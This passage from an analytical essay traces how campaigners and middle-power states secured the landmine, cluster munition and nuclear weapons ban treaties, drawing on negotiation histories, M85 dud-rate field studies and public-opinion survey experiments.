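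The deadline was risky but shrewd, because it forced governments to decide. Until then, a government could say it supported a ban and wait for Russia and China to join, without committing itself to anything. Now it would have to sign or refuse on a known date, with its national campaign watching. The deadline also left little time for the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the United States and others wanted to negotiate step by step and every member had a veto. Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that Canada spoke in favour of Geneva talks without ever naming a date for them, and that sources close to Canada were content to see them blocked until the Ottawa text was finished.

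Several sponsor states shared the work. Austria wrote the drafts, and Austria, Germany and Belgium held meetings on them between February and June 1997. Norway hosted the final negotiation in Oslo, and the South African ambassador Jacob Selebi chaired it. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) put campaigners on their delegations in Oslo, and some of these campaigners negotiated as full diplomats on the article covering aid for mine clearance and victims.

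Two rules replaced the veto in Oslo. Only states that had endorsed a declaration in Brussels supporting a comprehensive ban could take part fully, while others could observe. If the participants could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority would decide. With about 90 full participants, a government needed some 60 votes to change a clause in the Austrian draft, whereas in the CCW a single objection had been enough to keep a clause out. African states, many of them with mines in their soil, made up about a third of the participants. They opposed all exceptions and could come close to blocking an amendment by themselves.

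The delegates never actually voted. Selebi judged where the majority lay, and the minority gave way because it could count.

Moving to a forum of supporters worked for mines because a treaty that only some countries joined was still worth having. If Mozambique stops laying mines, its farmers are safer whatever China does. Maslen and Herby make a similar point about the number of ratifications, arguing that even a few parties applying the treaty would bring real benefits. The approach does not suit every weapon. A government that keeps a weapon mainly because its rival has it would have less reason to join a treaty without that rival.

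### The American request in Oslo

The United States had stayed outside the process until 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference, when it announced that it would take part and seek changes. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, it wanted:

- an exemption for mines in Korea, which it later exchanged for a nine-year delay in applying parts of the treaty;
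- a definition that would permit American anti-tank systems which scatter anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank ones to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them;
- stronger rules on reporting.

It also sought a right to withdraw if attacked.

The Americans' second request was to broaden the draft's allowance for "anti-handling devices", which explode when someone tampers with an anti-tank mine. The draft already allowed these devices if they were attached to the mine or placed under it, and the Americans proposed to add "or near" it. Their scattered anti-personnel mines would then have counted as anti-handling devices, which one negotiator compared to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Clinton's complaint that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems but not his was partly fair, since several European armies had mines with attached devices, which remained legal.

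On 16 September the American delegation asked for a 24-hour pause to look for support. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton about the United States dropping every demand except the delay, and the ICBL denounced the idea as soon as it heard. The next day the Americans withdrew their proposals, and the conference agreed on the text without them. Clinton said he could not sign while 37,000 American troops in Korea faced an army of a million.

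The refusal kept out the United States, the world's strongest military power and probably the biggest contributor to mine clearance. The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines* pointed out that the absent countries had more than half the world's population. But most of those people lived in China and India, and delegates in Oslo thought that neither China nor Russia would have signed even a much weaker text. A weaker text would therefore realistically have added only the United States and perhaps a few of its allies. Even American participation was uncertain, because it would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

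In return, the treaty had no exceptions. Venezuela also wanted to keep the right to use mines in an emergency, and the conference could hardly have refused it after exempting the United States. The pressure had some effect on the United States even though it stayed outside the treaty. On the day he refused to sign, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that it could stop using anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea by 2003, and he proposed raising spending on mine clearance by about a quarter.

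The treaty gives each party four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its mined land, with extensions for countries that need longer. Parties may keep only as many mines as they need to train deminers.

### Price's account of grafting

The political scientist Richard Price offered one of the best-known explanations of the campaign's success in a 1998 article, *Reversing the Gun Sights*. He called the central technique "grafting". In his account, campaigners attached the ban to rules that governments already professed, such as the protection of civilians, and likened mines to weapons that states had already outlawed, above all poison gas. They therefore did not need to persuade governments of a new moral principle. Grafting also shifted the burden of proof to defence ministries, which had to show why mines deserved different treatment.

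The documents largely support him. Blagden's study claims that mines had probably killed and injured more people in 50 years than nuclear and chemical weapons combined. Austria modelled its first draft partly on the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons. In Oslo, the United States and Britain tried and failed to keep the preamble from implying that mines are inherently indiscriminate.

Governments only partly accepted the comparison. The prohibition in Austria's first draft described mines as excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Some states objected that this wording made them lawbreakers for having used mines in the past, and Austria removed it. The principles remained in the preamble, where they did not imply that any state had broken the law.

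Grafting also explains the timing poorly. The diplomats who wrote the CCW in 1980 knew about the 1925 ban on gas and the even older principle of distinction, but they only restricted mines. At the time, they could assume that a responsible army would keep its minefields under control. By 1996, evidence from surgeons, deminers and Blagden had made that assumption very hard to defend. Without that evidence, the comparison with poison gas would have looked like rhetoric.

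### Cold War, middle powers and cheap signatures

The end of the Cold War probably helped make the ban possible. NATO had planned to use mines to slow a Soviet armoured attack, which few people expected by the 1990s. American allies could also disagree with Washington more safely, and peace agreements in Cambodia and Mozambique sent refugees and aid workers back into mined countryside. But the Cold War was long over when the CCW talks failed in May 1996, so its end cannot explain why a ban succeeded 16 months later.

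Another explanation is that leading a popular humanitarian treaty gave influence and prestige to middle powers such as Canada, Norway and Austria, which could not compete in military strength. South Africa's new democratic government had similar reasons. This explains well why the ICBL found sponsor states so quickly, but the campaign still mattered, because Axworthy could gain prestige from a ban only once many people wanted one. The Norwegian Nobel Committee, in a statement quoted in the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines*, called the treaty "to a considerable extent" a result of the campaigners' work. Party politics also helped. Britain renounced mines in May 1997, weeks after electing a Labour government that had promised to do so.

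The hardest objection to answer is that most signatories gave up little. The countries expected to stay out included both Koreas, India, Pakistan, Israel, Syria, Greece and Turkey, nearly all of which had a hostile neighbour across a land border. Governments that thought they might soon need mines mostly kept them, as realists would predict. The Arms Control Association also noted that almost three-quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem. This is weaker evidence, because Britain and Italy had few mines in their own soil but had made and stored a great many.

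But the ease of giving up mines cannot explain why about 50 governments supported a ban in October 1996 and 122 signed one in December 1997. Nobody invented a substitute for the mine in those 14 months, and the armies concerned did not regard the loss as trivial. Almost two years after Canada signed, Friesen (1999) was still trying to work out what losing mines would mean for land forces, in a study for Canada's defence department.

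Japan's government eventually signed the treaty against the advice of its own defence officials. At the Oslo conference, Japan had wanted states to be able to delay applying the treaty, and its Defense Agency had doubts about a ban. The day after the conference ended, Foreign Minister Keizo Obuchi told reporters that Japan would contradict itself if it paid to remove mines in Cambodia while rejecting the treaty. Japan signed that December, although the United States, whose forces protected it, had refused. Geography doesn't explain the change, because Japan was already an island country with less use for mines than South Korea when it asked for a delay.

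## How field evidence shaped the ban on cluster munitions

Campaigners relied largely on evidence from fields and olive groves in southern Lebanon to defeat the argument that better engineering would protect civilians without depriving armies of cluster munitions. The weapon's defenders could make this argument because a cluster munition endangers a farmer years after a war only if part of it failed to explode, whereas an anti-personnel mine works as intended when someone steps on it.

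### The weapon and its duds

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. The negotiators argued most about the M85, an Israeli bomblet that several European armies had bought. A typical artillery shell holds 49 M85s, opens about 500 metres above the ground and spreads them over a circle up to 200 metres across. Each bomblet weighs about 300 grams, can pierce ten centimetres of armour, and throws out fragments that are likely to kill anyone within ten metres.

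A dud is a bomblet that has not exploded as intended and remains on or under the ground, and the dud rate is the share of bomblets that become duds. Even a low rate can leave many duds, because armies fire bomblets in very large numbers. Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* gives the example of the American CBU-87 bomb, which contains 202 bomblets. If 5 percent fail, one such bomb leaves as many unexploded items as 202 ordinary bombs with the same failure rate.

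### Why governments restricted napalm first

In the mid-1970s seven governments led by Sweden proposed banning cluster munitions and napalm, a burning gel, both of which American forces had used heavily in Vietnam. The cluster munitions proposal met resistance, and by 1976 the group was concentrating on weapons where agreement looked more likely. When states prepared the CCW negotiations, only Mexico still asked for a ban on cluster munitions. The 1980 convention restricted incendiary weapons such as napalm but not cluster munitions.

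Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, attributes the difference to salience, the amount of attention an issue receives. In *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* between 1945 and 1980, napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions. The papers mentioned protests and other efforts to mobilise people against napalm 14 times as often as those against cluster munitions. In UN General Assembly debates, the gap in attention was more than 20 to 1. Readers already knew napalm from the Korean War and knew that it burned people. Coverage of cluster munitions seldom described particular injuries and never connected the weapon with an anti-war demonstration. Two UN Secretaries-General campaigned for rules on napalm but neglected cluster munitions. The ICRC raised both, probably because it reviewed weapons systematically and relied less on the news.

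The order of events during the Korean War supports Rosert's claim that attention to napalm came before the campaign against it. Napalm had been in the news for a year before anyone publicly blamed a government for using it, and for almost two years before protests began. But a comparison of two weapons can't rule out other differences between them, and the napalm rule also required armies to give up little. It protects civilians and still lets armies burn enemy soldiers in open country. A complete ban on cluster munitions would have restricted them much more.

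PRIF's *Permissive Effects of International Norms* summarises Rosert's further argument that the rules against incendiary weapons and landmines themselves delayed one against cluster munitions. This is plausible, since a government that has just dealt with the most notorious weapon can easily treat the remaining ones as acceptable.

### Lebanon and the opening of the Oslo process

Israel's 34-day war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006 gave cluster munitions the attention they had lacked. Working from Israeli press reports, the UN's mine action centre in southern Lebanon estimated that around four million bomblets had been used and that a quarter of them, about a million, had failed to explode. Most of the bomblets were old American models. By October 2007 the centre had recorded 943 places where cluster munitions had struck.

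At the CCW's review conference that November, the major military powers would agree only to further discussion. Norway then did as Canada had done with mines and took the issue out of the CCW, which works by consensus. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Norway steered the process with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, through conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington to a final negotiation in Dublin. The rival process had a small effect on the CCW, whose members agreed in November 2007 to "negotiate a proposal", although Russia said it doubted there was yet any practical basis for negotiating.

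*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009) recounts these negotiations. Borrie took part in them as a UN researcher, and Norway paid for the book, but he is candid about quarrels among the campaigners. The Cluster Munition Coalition brought together many groups from the landmine campaign, including Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and Norwegian People's Aid, a trade union charity that clears mines. The coalition adopted the phrase "unacceptable harm" in January 2007, a month before governments did. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch later called it a "catchphrase" in the Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another*.

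The phrase was useful because it was vague. A government that wanted to ban every cluster munition could sign the Oslo declaration alongside one that wanted to ban only its oldest stock. After Oslo, some of the coalition's leaders wanted to demand a ban on all cluster munitions. Goose and others feared that governments would accuse the coalition of changing its demand as soon as they had met it. After about five weeks of argument, the leaders agreed to call for a treaty "banning cluster munitions" and to describe the new wording as an update.

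Campaigners at the conferences could speak in the open working sessions but could not formally propose amendments, so they worked closely with delegations that could. Robert Mtonga, a Zambian campaigner, encouraged the more than 50 African states that came to Vienna to speak up, and the UN Development Programme helped affected countries to attend. In all, 138 states came to Vienna, almost twice as many as had gone to Lima. Most of the newcomers saw no reason to exempt any cluster munitions from the ban. Their position worried a group of about 15 mostly Western governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, that owned cluster munitions and wanted to keep some of them.

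### Testing the claims for the M85

These governments pointed to the M85 as proof that cluster munitions could be safe. The M85 is a bomblet with a second mechanism that should detonate it a few seconds after impact if the main fuse fails. Makers and armies said that fewer than 1 percent became duds. According to Norwegian People's Aid, test results showing such low rates had persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy bomblets of this kind. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74 percent.

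In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked these claims against what lay on the ground. Colin King had been a bomb disposal officer in the British Army, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid and helped lead the coalition. Their backgrounds made it hard for officials to dismiss the results as the work of people who knew nothing about weapons.

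Israel had not disclosed how many M85s it fired or where, so the researchers estimated the numbers from debris. They confirmed 19 places where M85s had landed and examined six closely. At four of these, a clearance team searched the surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 centimetres, and mapped each dud. Each shell held 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a heavy base unit, so the researchers counted these remains to estimate how many bomblets had fallen. At one site near the village of Aytarun they found four base units, so at most 196 bomblets had landed there, and at least 19 of them were duds.

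Three sites gave enough evidence for a firm figure:

| Where the figure comes from | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian army tests, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| First site near Aytarun | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Site at Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers counted only shells that had opened properly. At Bafliyah, three more shells had hit the ground unopened or had opened too low, and including them would have raised the rate there to 25 percent.

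The sample was small, at most eight shells, and it was biased. Clearance teams had reported these places because they contained duds, so a shell whose bomblets all exploded would never have entered the study. But this bias cannot explain the result. If the true rate were 1 percent and bomblets failed independently, about 39 percent of shells would leave at least one dud, and those shells would average 1.3 duds each. The shells in Lebanon averaged more than five. The study is strong evidence that the makers' figure was wrong in combat, but much weaker evidence that 10 percent was the average across Lebanon, which King and colleagues did not claim. At another site, a British charity had estimated between 1.5 and 3 percent after a quick visit, though it expected a proper search to find more.

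The tests had misled armies because they were too easy. Norway fired its 192 shells onto a flat field of hard gravel, where the main fuse nearly always works. The backup mechanism was therefore needed only 35 times, and it failed nine times. Without it, the tests would have produced 130 duds, a rate of 1.38 percent, instead of 104. The mechanism also cannot work unless the bomblet has armed itself on the way down, and bomblets often damage one another as they leave the spinning shell. A stronger propellant charge spins the shell faster and causes more damage. In the tests, it raised the dud rate from 0.92 to 1.47 percent. When asked at an ICRC meeting in April 2007 why nobody tested on softer, overgrown ground, Dullum replied that regular tests there would leave Norway with its own problem of unexploded bomblets.

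An army that fires 1,000 shells with 49 bomblets each scatters 49,000 bomblets, leaving 490 duds if 1 percent fail to explode and 4,900 if 10 percent do. Britain fired 2,098 such shells in Iraq in 2003. At the failure rate its commanders assumed, they would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian explosives expert who worked there remembered finding two to four per shell, which would mean a total of about 4,000 to 8,000.

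Some makers and governments preferred to count only "hazardous" duds, those that had armed. The M85's maker claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06 percent. In Lebanon about half of the duds were armed, so the comparable figure was around 5 percent. The Norwegian researchers also put 133 unarmed duds, 93 of them M85s, into cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. They had expected none to explode, but 32 did. Norwegian People's Aid republished the study unchanged in 2025, after Lithuania had left the treaty and the United States had sent cluster munitions to Ukraine (*Notice of Re-Release*, 2025).

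### Who had to prove what

Germany had proposed a CCW protocol that would immediately ban the use of cluster munitions if 1 percent or more of their bomblets became "dangerous" duds, and would allow reliable and accurate ones for another ten years. Under this rule, critics of a weapon would have to show that it failed too often, usually without access to the army's data. The coalition wanted the treaty to define cluster munitions broadly, ban them all, and then exclude a weapon only if its owner could justify the exception. In October 2007 its coordinator, Thomas Nash, urged the seven governments running the process to take this approach, because it would force states that wanted exceptions to supply better evidence.

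The draft for the Vienna conference that December followed the coalition's approach. It defined a cluster munition as one designed to release explosive submunitions, then added that the term "does not mean the following" and left three blank lines. To exempt a weapon, Britain or Switzerland now had to fill in a blank and defend the exemption in front of more than a hundred governments.

King and his colleagues presented their study in Vienna. Austria had sent out the draft three weeks earlier with blanks for exempted weapons, and the study made it very hard to fill them with the M85. Borrie thinks the study "effectively won the burden of proof battle". Governments that owned the M85 had already struggled to defend it at the ICRC meeting in April, where a Swiss official, pressed to say why he trusted his country's M85s, resorted to saying that workers had assembled them in Switzerland. In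 Vienna, some governments cited the ICRC's call for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions to argue that other models should be allowed. The ICRC delegation replied that these words described nearly all existing models and were not a test that some could pass.

The study also showed that nobody could enforce a percentage limit on duds. To be 95 percent confident that the true dud rate is below 1 percent, a tester who drops 10,000 bomblets must find no more than 83 duds. Norway found 104 in a slightly smaller sample, so its M85s missed the limit it had announced in 2004 for all terrain and weather. Few countries could afford tests of that size, and fewer would publish them. Although the evidence had isolated them, Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland were still defending self-destructing bomblets in Wellington two months later.

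### What Article 2 still allows

The final treaty excludes munitions that release only smoke, flares or chaff, those made only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also excludes a weapon with explosive submunitions if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and attack a single target;
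- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if it fails to explode.

The M85 meets none of these criteria, while the German SMArt 155 and French-Swedish BONUS artillery shells meet all of them. Each shell releases two submunitions that search for a vehicle below and fire only if they find one.

Costa Rica, Lebanon, Mexico, Zambia and others had wanted no exception for explosive submunitions. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on the definition, asked governments that wanted an exception to justify it. He also asked its opponents what harm sensor-guided shells had done. They could cite little, because armies had hardly used the shells in war. No one had tested them on the scale that King's team thought necessary either, since each one costs too much. The negotiators therefore accepted design features in place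 of the kind of field evidence that had discredited the M85.

This was inconsistent but reasonable, because limiting the number of submunitions greatly reduces the number of duds. Even if 10 percent failed, a thousand shells with two submunitions each would leave 200 duds, compared with 4,900 from a thousand shells carrying M85s. The exception also let Germany and France keep a replacement, which made it easier for them to give up their other cluster munitions. Norway gave up more than most countries, since cluster shells made up 40 percent of its artillery ammunition.

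### Why Britain changed its position

Britain arrived in Dublin in May 2008 still intending to keep the M85 and a rocket-launched bomblet, the M73. Its case had long been weak. When the British army tested its own M85s on the Norwegian range in 2005, 2.3 percent failed. The Ministry of Defence combined this result with older factory tests and reported 1.9 percent.

Landmine Action and Oxfam lobbied ministers as well as officials. In January 2008 they and a group of MPs had breakfast with the foreign, defence and development secretaries. Des Browne, the defence secretary, insisted that the army needed the M85, but the campaigners left convinced that the government wanted to join the treaty. They then paid for an opinion poll of almost 2,000 adults, in which nearly 80 percent supported a ban. As with mines, campaigners also found soldiers to answer the claim of military need. On 19 May, the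 day the conference opened, *The Times* printed a letter from retired generals, including Michael Rose and Rupert Smith, urging the government to give up its remaining stocks.

Two days later Prime Minister Gordon Brown told his negotiators to "work intensively" for a ban and ordered a review of the remaining weapons. His party was about to lose a by-election in a seat it had held by 7,000 votes, and he badly needed a success. On 28 May he announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service.

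Borrie suspects that the government had decided by the middle of the first week and spent the rest bargaining for better terms. The dates fit this reading. The study alone cannot explain the change, since British officials had known its findings for five months and kept defending the M85. But the study left them without a convincing humanitarian case for the weapon when Brown had political reasons to give it up.

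### Fighting alongside the United States

Britain also worried about the United States, its main ally, which stayed outside the process and intended to keep its cluster munitions. The draft treaty forbade parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what it banned. Australia, Canada, Japan and several NATO members feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted for taking part in an operation in which American forces used cluster bombs.

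Article 21, the compromise, requires a party to encourage other states to join, to tell its allies about its obligations, and to do its best to discourage them from using cluster munitions. It also allows the party's forces to join "military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that might use them. A Canadian officer under fire may therefore call for American air support, even if the pilot might drop a cluster bomb. A party still may not use cluster munitions itself, or expressly ask for them when the choice of munition is entirely its own.

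Britain also wanted an explicit right to host allies that stockpiled cluster munitions, because American bases on British territory probably held some. Many delegations saw this as a loophole, and Britain dropped the demand on the last night of negotiations. The final text does not mention foreign bases, so it leaves open whether a party may let an ally store cluster munitions on its territory.

The coalition called Article 21 the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". It objected that the permission to cooperate begins with the word "notwithstanding" and so appears to override the ban on assistance. On 28 May the coalition's leaders asked for softer wording, but Canada's chief negotiator, Earl Turcotte, told them his instructions allowed no change. Norway, itself a NATO member, had argued throughout that its allies were exaggerating the problem. Most of NATO had joined the landmine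 treaty, which contained almost the same ban on assistance and no such article.

Defenders of the article replied that cluster munitions differed from mines. A country can ask an ally not to lay mines in its sector, but its troops may depend for their lives on American artillery and aircraft, which routinely carried cluster munitions. This is a fair reason for protecting individual soldiers from prosecution, but a poorer one for wording that leaves their governments' duties so unclear. By the last night, the Irish chairman, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, was confident that he would get a treaty with or without Britain. The concession still mattered because other American allies with stockpiles would have found it harder to join without Britain.

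## How campaigners obtained a nuclear ban treaty without the nuclear-armed states

After the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, campaigners sought a nuclear ban that did not depend on the nuclear-armed governments, which the churches had failed to persuade. Countries without nuclear weapons, which are most of the world, would write a treaty outlawing the weapons and so make it disreputable to keep them. According to Considine, supporters accepted that nuclear-armed states and their allies would not sign at first, but expected the norm against possession to grow stronger as more states joined. Beatrice Fihn, who then led the campaign, described the approach at Harvard as "Not to wait for the worst states to start leading", the Harvard Gazette reports.

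This plan had a weakness that the landmine campaign did not, because nearly every country likely to join a nuclear ban had already renounced the weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. The NPT lets five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear arsenals in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. A ban joined only by countries without nuclear weapons would not directly remove any warheads, so it could reduce arsenals only by influencing governments that had refused to sign.

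### The argument from disaster relief

In April 2010 the president of the ICRC, Jakob Kellenberger, called on states to negotiate a treaty to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. He reminded diplomats in Geneva that Marcel Junod, an ICRC doctor, had reached Hiroshima in September 1945 and found little left of its medical services. The bomb had killed or injured about 270 of the city's 300 doctors and 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses. Kellenberger said that the ICRC found it hard to see how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with the laws of war, and that nobody had the means to help the victims.

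Kellenberger's point about relief was the newer of the two and the more useful to campaigners. A nuclear explosion over a city destroys hospitals and injures the staff needed to treat survivors. Radiation keeps outside rescuers away in the first days, when help matters most, and even rich countries have specialised beds for only a small number of people with severe burns. In a 2014 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, John Borrie, the historian of the cluster munition talks, and his colleague Tim Caughley concluded that the UN's relief agencies could not respond adequately to a detonation in a populated area. The physicians' group IPPNW (International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War) had argued since the 1980s that prevention was the only treatment. At a UN conference in December 2026, it was still appealing to the medical principle of preventing what cannot be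 cured (IPPNW, 2026).

Officials in nuclear-armed states hardly disputed the medical facts, but they could accept them and still defend deterrence. Nuclear deterrence, unlike the use of mines, depends on the threat of suffering, so its defenders can reply that nobody has started a nuclear war because it would be so horrific. The relief argument was therefore most persuasive to governments that had no nuclear weapons and would have to live with the results of a war between other countries.

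### Three conferences and a vote

IPPNW's Australian branch launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Melbourne in 2007 and modelled it on the landmine campaign. Like that campaign, ICAN needed sponsor states, and Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear weapons do to people.

| Conference | Date | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | March 2013 | 127 | Norway concluded that no state or international body could cope adequately with the immediate emergency |
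| Nayarit, Mexico | February 2014 | 146 | The Mexican chairman called for a legally binding treaty |
| Vienna | December 2014 | 158 | Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 127 states eventually endorsed the pledge |

The five NPT nuclear powers jointly boycotted the Oslo meeting, saying it would distract from more practical steps. The United States and Britain later attended the Vienna meeting. The five powers' absence from the first two meetings probably helped the campaign, since nobody there much wanted to steer the discussion back to military balance.

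Survivors of the atomic bombings and people from nuclear test areas testified at the conferences. Fihn told her Harvard audience that she wanted diplomats to hear about children in Nagasaki searching for water and their parents, and about the miscarriages and stigma that women suffered afterwards. Setsuko Thurlow was a 13-year-old schoolgirl in Hiroshima when the bomb fell, and she watched her sister and her sister's four-year-old child die begging for water. She and Fihn accepted the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize on ICAN's behalf. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) describes how she told the story again at the UN in November 2026.

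The campaign then needed a forum without a veto. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations under rules that allowed majority decisions. No nuclear-armed state took part. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the essay *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* calls "a daring act of self-empowerment". The Netherlands voted against the treaty and Singapore abstained.

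Norway, which had helped lead the talks on landmines and cluster munitions, did not take part in the nuclear ban talks. A new government took office there in October 2013, and in 2016 Norway and most other NATO members voted against opening negotiations. Norway would not join a treaty that rejected the threat to use nuclear weapons, because NATO's defence partly depends on that threat.

### What the parties promise

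Each party undertakes never to:

- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- use them or threaten to use them;
- transfer them, or receive them from anyone;
- let another state station them on its territory;
- help, encourage or induce anyone to do any of these things.

The first draft of the treaty did not ban threats to use nuclear weapons, partly because some delegations thought the UN Charter already did. The negotiators added the ban in the final weeks. A government that joins therefore rejects nuclear deterrence as well as the weapons, much as Pope Francis did later that year.

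A nuclear-armed state may join the treaty after disarming, or while still armed if it immediately takes its weapons off operational status and destroys them on an agreed schedule. In 2022 the parties set a limit of ten years for destroying the weapons, and 90 days for a state that hosts an ally's weapons to have them removed. Parties must also help people harmed on their territory by nuclear use or testing, and clean up contaminated land. For countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where others tested their bombs, these duties have more practical value than the prohibitions.

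### Whether allied parliaments could be moved

Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American nuclear bombs, and other allies rely on American nuclear protection. If one of their parliaments insisted on joining the treaty, the bombs would have to leave or the alliance would have to change its plans. This was the campaign's most direct way to use the stigma against nuclear weapons to change what states did.

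Among NATO members, campaigners had the most success in the Netherlands. PAX, a peace organisation descended from the Interchurch Peace Council that had fought the cruise missiles, collected some 45,000 signatures with partners including the Dutch Red Cross. The petition forced a parliamentary debate in 2016, and parliament then pressed the government to join the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. Its delegation argued for a text compatible with NATO membership, failed to get one, and cast the only vote against the treaty. The nuclear bombs stationed in the Netherlands remained there.

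Other governments resisted in similar ways. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign, and it has since joined NATO. Both houses of the Swiss parliament told their government to join, but in 2024 the government decided against it. Germany sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's parties but not to the third, in March 2025. No NATO member has joined the treaty. Gibbons (2017), in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, notes that around the time of the 2017 UN vote, Germany revealed it had examined whether it could legally help pay for French and British nuclear weapons.

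American pressure explains part of this. The Belfer Center's *Superpower Norm Suppression* outlines Gibbons's later research on the tactics Washington uses to stop campaigners from turning new norms into treaties. In October 2016 American officials urged NATO allies to vote against the negotiations rather than abstain. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis warned Sweden that signing could damage military cooperation. In 2020, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed, the United States asked governments that had ratified it to withdraw. This pressure suggests that Washington did not think the treaty harmless, but it also made joining riskier for the governments whose membership would have mattered most.

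### Banks and pension funds

Some negotiators wanted an explicit ban on financing nuclear weapons, but the final text does not mention it. ICAN argues that lending to a manufacturer counts as prohibited assistance. With PAX, it has published lists of the banks and funds that invest in these manufacturers, so that customers can complain.

The timing of some investors' decisions supports the campaigners. In January 2018, six months after the UN vote, the Dutch civil service pension fund ABP, one of Europe's largest, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. ABP cited changes in society, including internationally. But Norway's state oil fund had begun excluding such companies by 2006, before ICAN existed, so investors could reach the same decision without a treaty.

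Divestment shows that the stigma attached to nuclear weapons has influenced some company boards, but its effect on the weapons themselves is harder to find. When a fund sells its shares, someone else buys them. The manufacturers' income comes from governments, which will pay more if the companies' borrowing costs rise, and which will not cancel a missile they regard as essential because a pension fund disapproves. There is no good evidence that any major contractor has left a nuclear programme because investors objected. Several European investors have also relaxed their rules on arms companies since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

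### How the public judges nuclear use

The campaigners' remaining way to influence the nuclear-armed states was through voters. If people found nuclear weapons abhorrent, leaders would hesitate to use them and perhaps to keep them. Political scientists have tested whether people do find them abhorrent with survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different versions of the same story and compare their answers.

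In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave survey respondents a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The American president could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, fewer than one in five respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack had only a 45 percent chance, just over half did. This shift suggests that many respondents did not regard the use of nuclear weapons as absolutely taboo.

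*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presented a much harsher choice. In July 2015, respondents read that Iran had attacked an American warship and that a land war to capture Tehran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was to bomb an Iranian city until the government surrendered. Each of the 780 adults surveyed considered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional strike that would kill 100,000 (The Journalist's Resource, *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians*).

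Most people approved of the bombing in all three versions, including about 60 percent of those who read that the strike would kill 2 million. But 52.3 percent of that group said they would prefer the land war. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, the margin of error is about six points, so opinion was roughly split. The gap between preference and approval is more informative, because it shows that some people who would not have chosen to destroy the city would still have supported a president who did. A leader in a crisis has more reason to care about approval than about preference.

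Sagan and Valentino also found that people who opposed the strikes judged nuclear and conventional bombing about equally unethical when each would kill 100,000 civilians. They objected to the killing and cared little about the type of bomb, which is a problem for a campaign that tries to stigmatise one weapon. Campaigners can take some hope from another version of the study, which included a diplomatic settlement that left Iran's supreme leader in place without political power. About as many people chose the settlement as had chosen the smaller nuclear strike.

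Approval of the atomic bombing of Japan fell from 85 percent in August 1945 to 46 percent in 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Sagan and Valentino think this decline would mislead a campaigner who took it as evidence of a growing norm against nuclear use, because pollsters asking about 1945 do not make people choose between foreign civilians and their own soldiers.

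Other experiments limit how far one can generalise. In American and Indian surveys described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of people supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. But none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so nobody had to fear retaliation. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on variations of the Iran story, concludes that attitudes depend heavily on context and personality. Public surveys are also an imperfect guide to what the few people who control nuclear weapons would do, and later studies have found large differences between officials and ordinary citizens.

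### Support for the ban treaty under criticism

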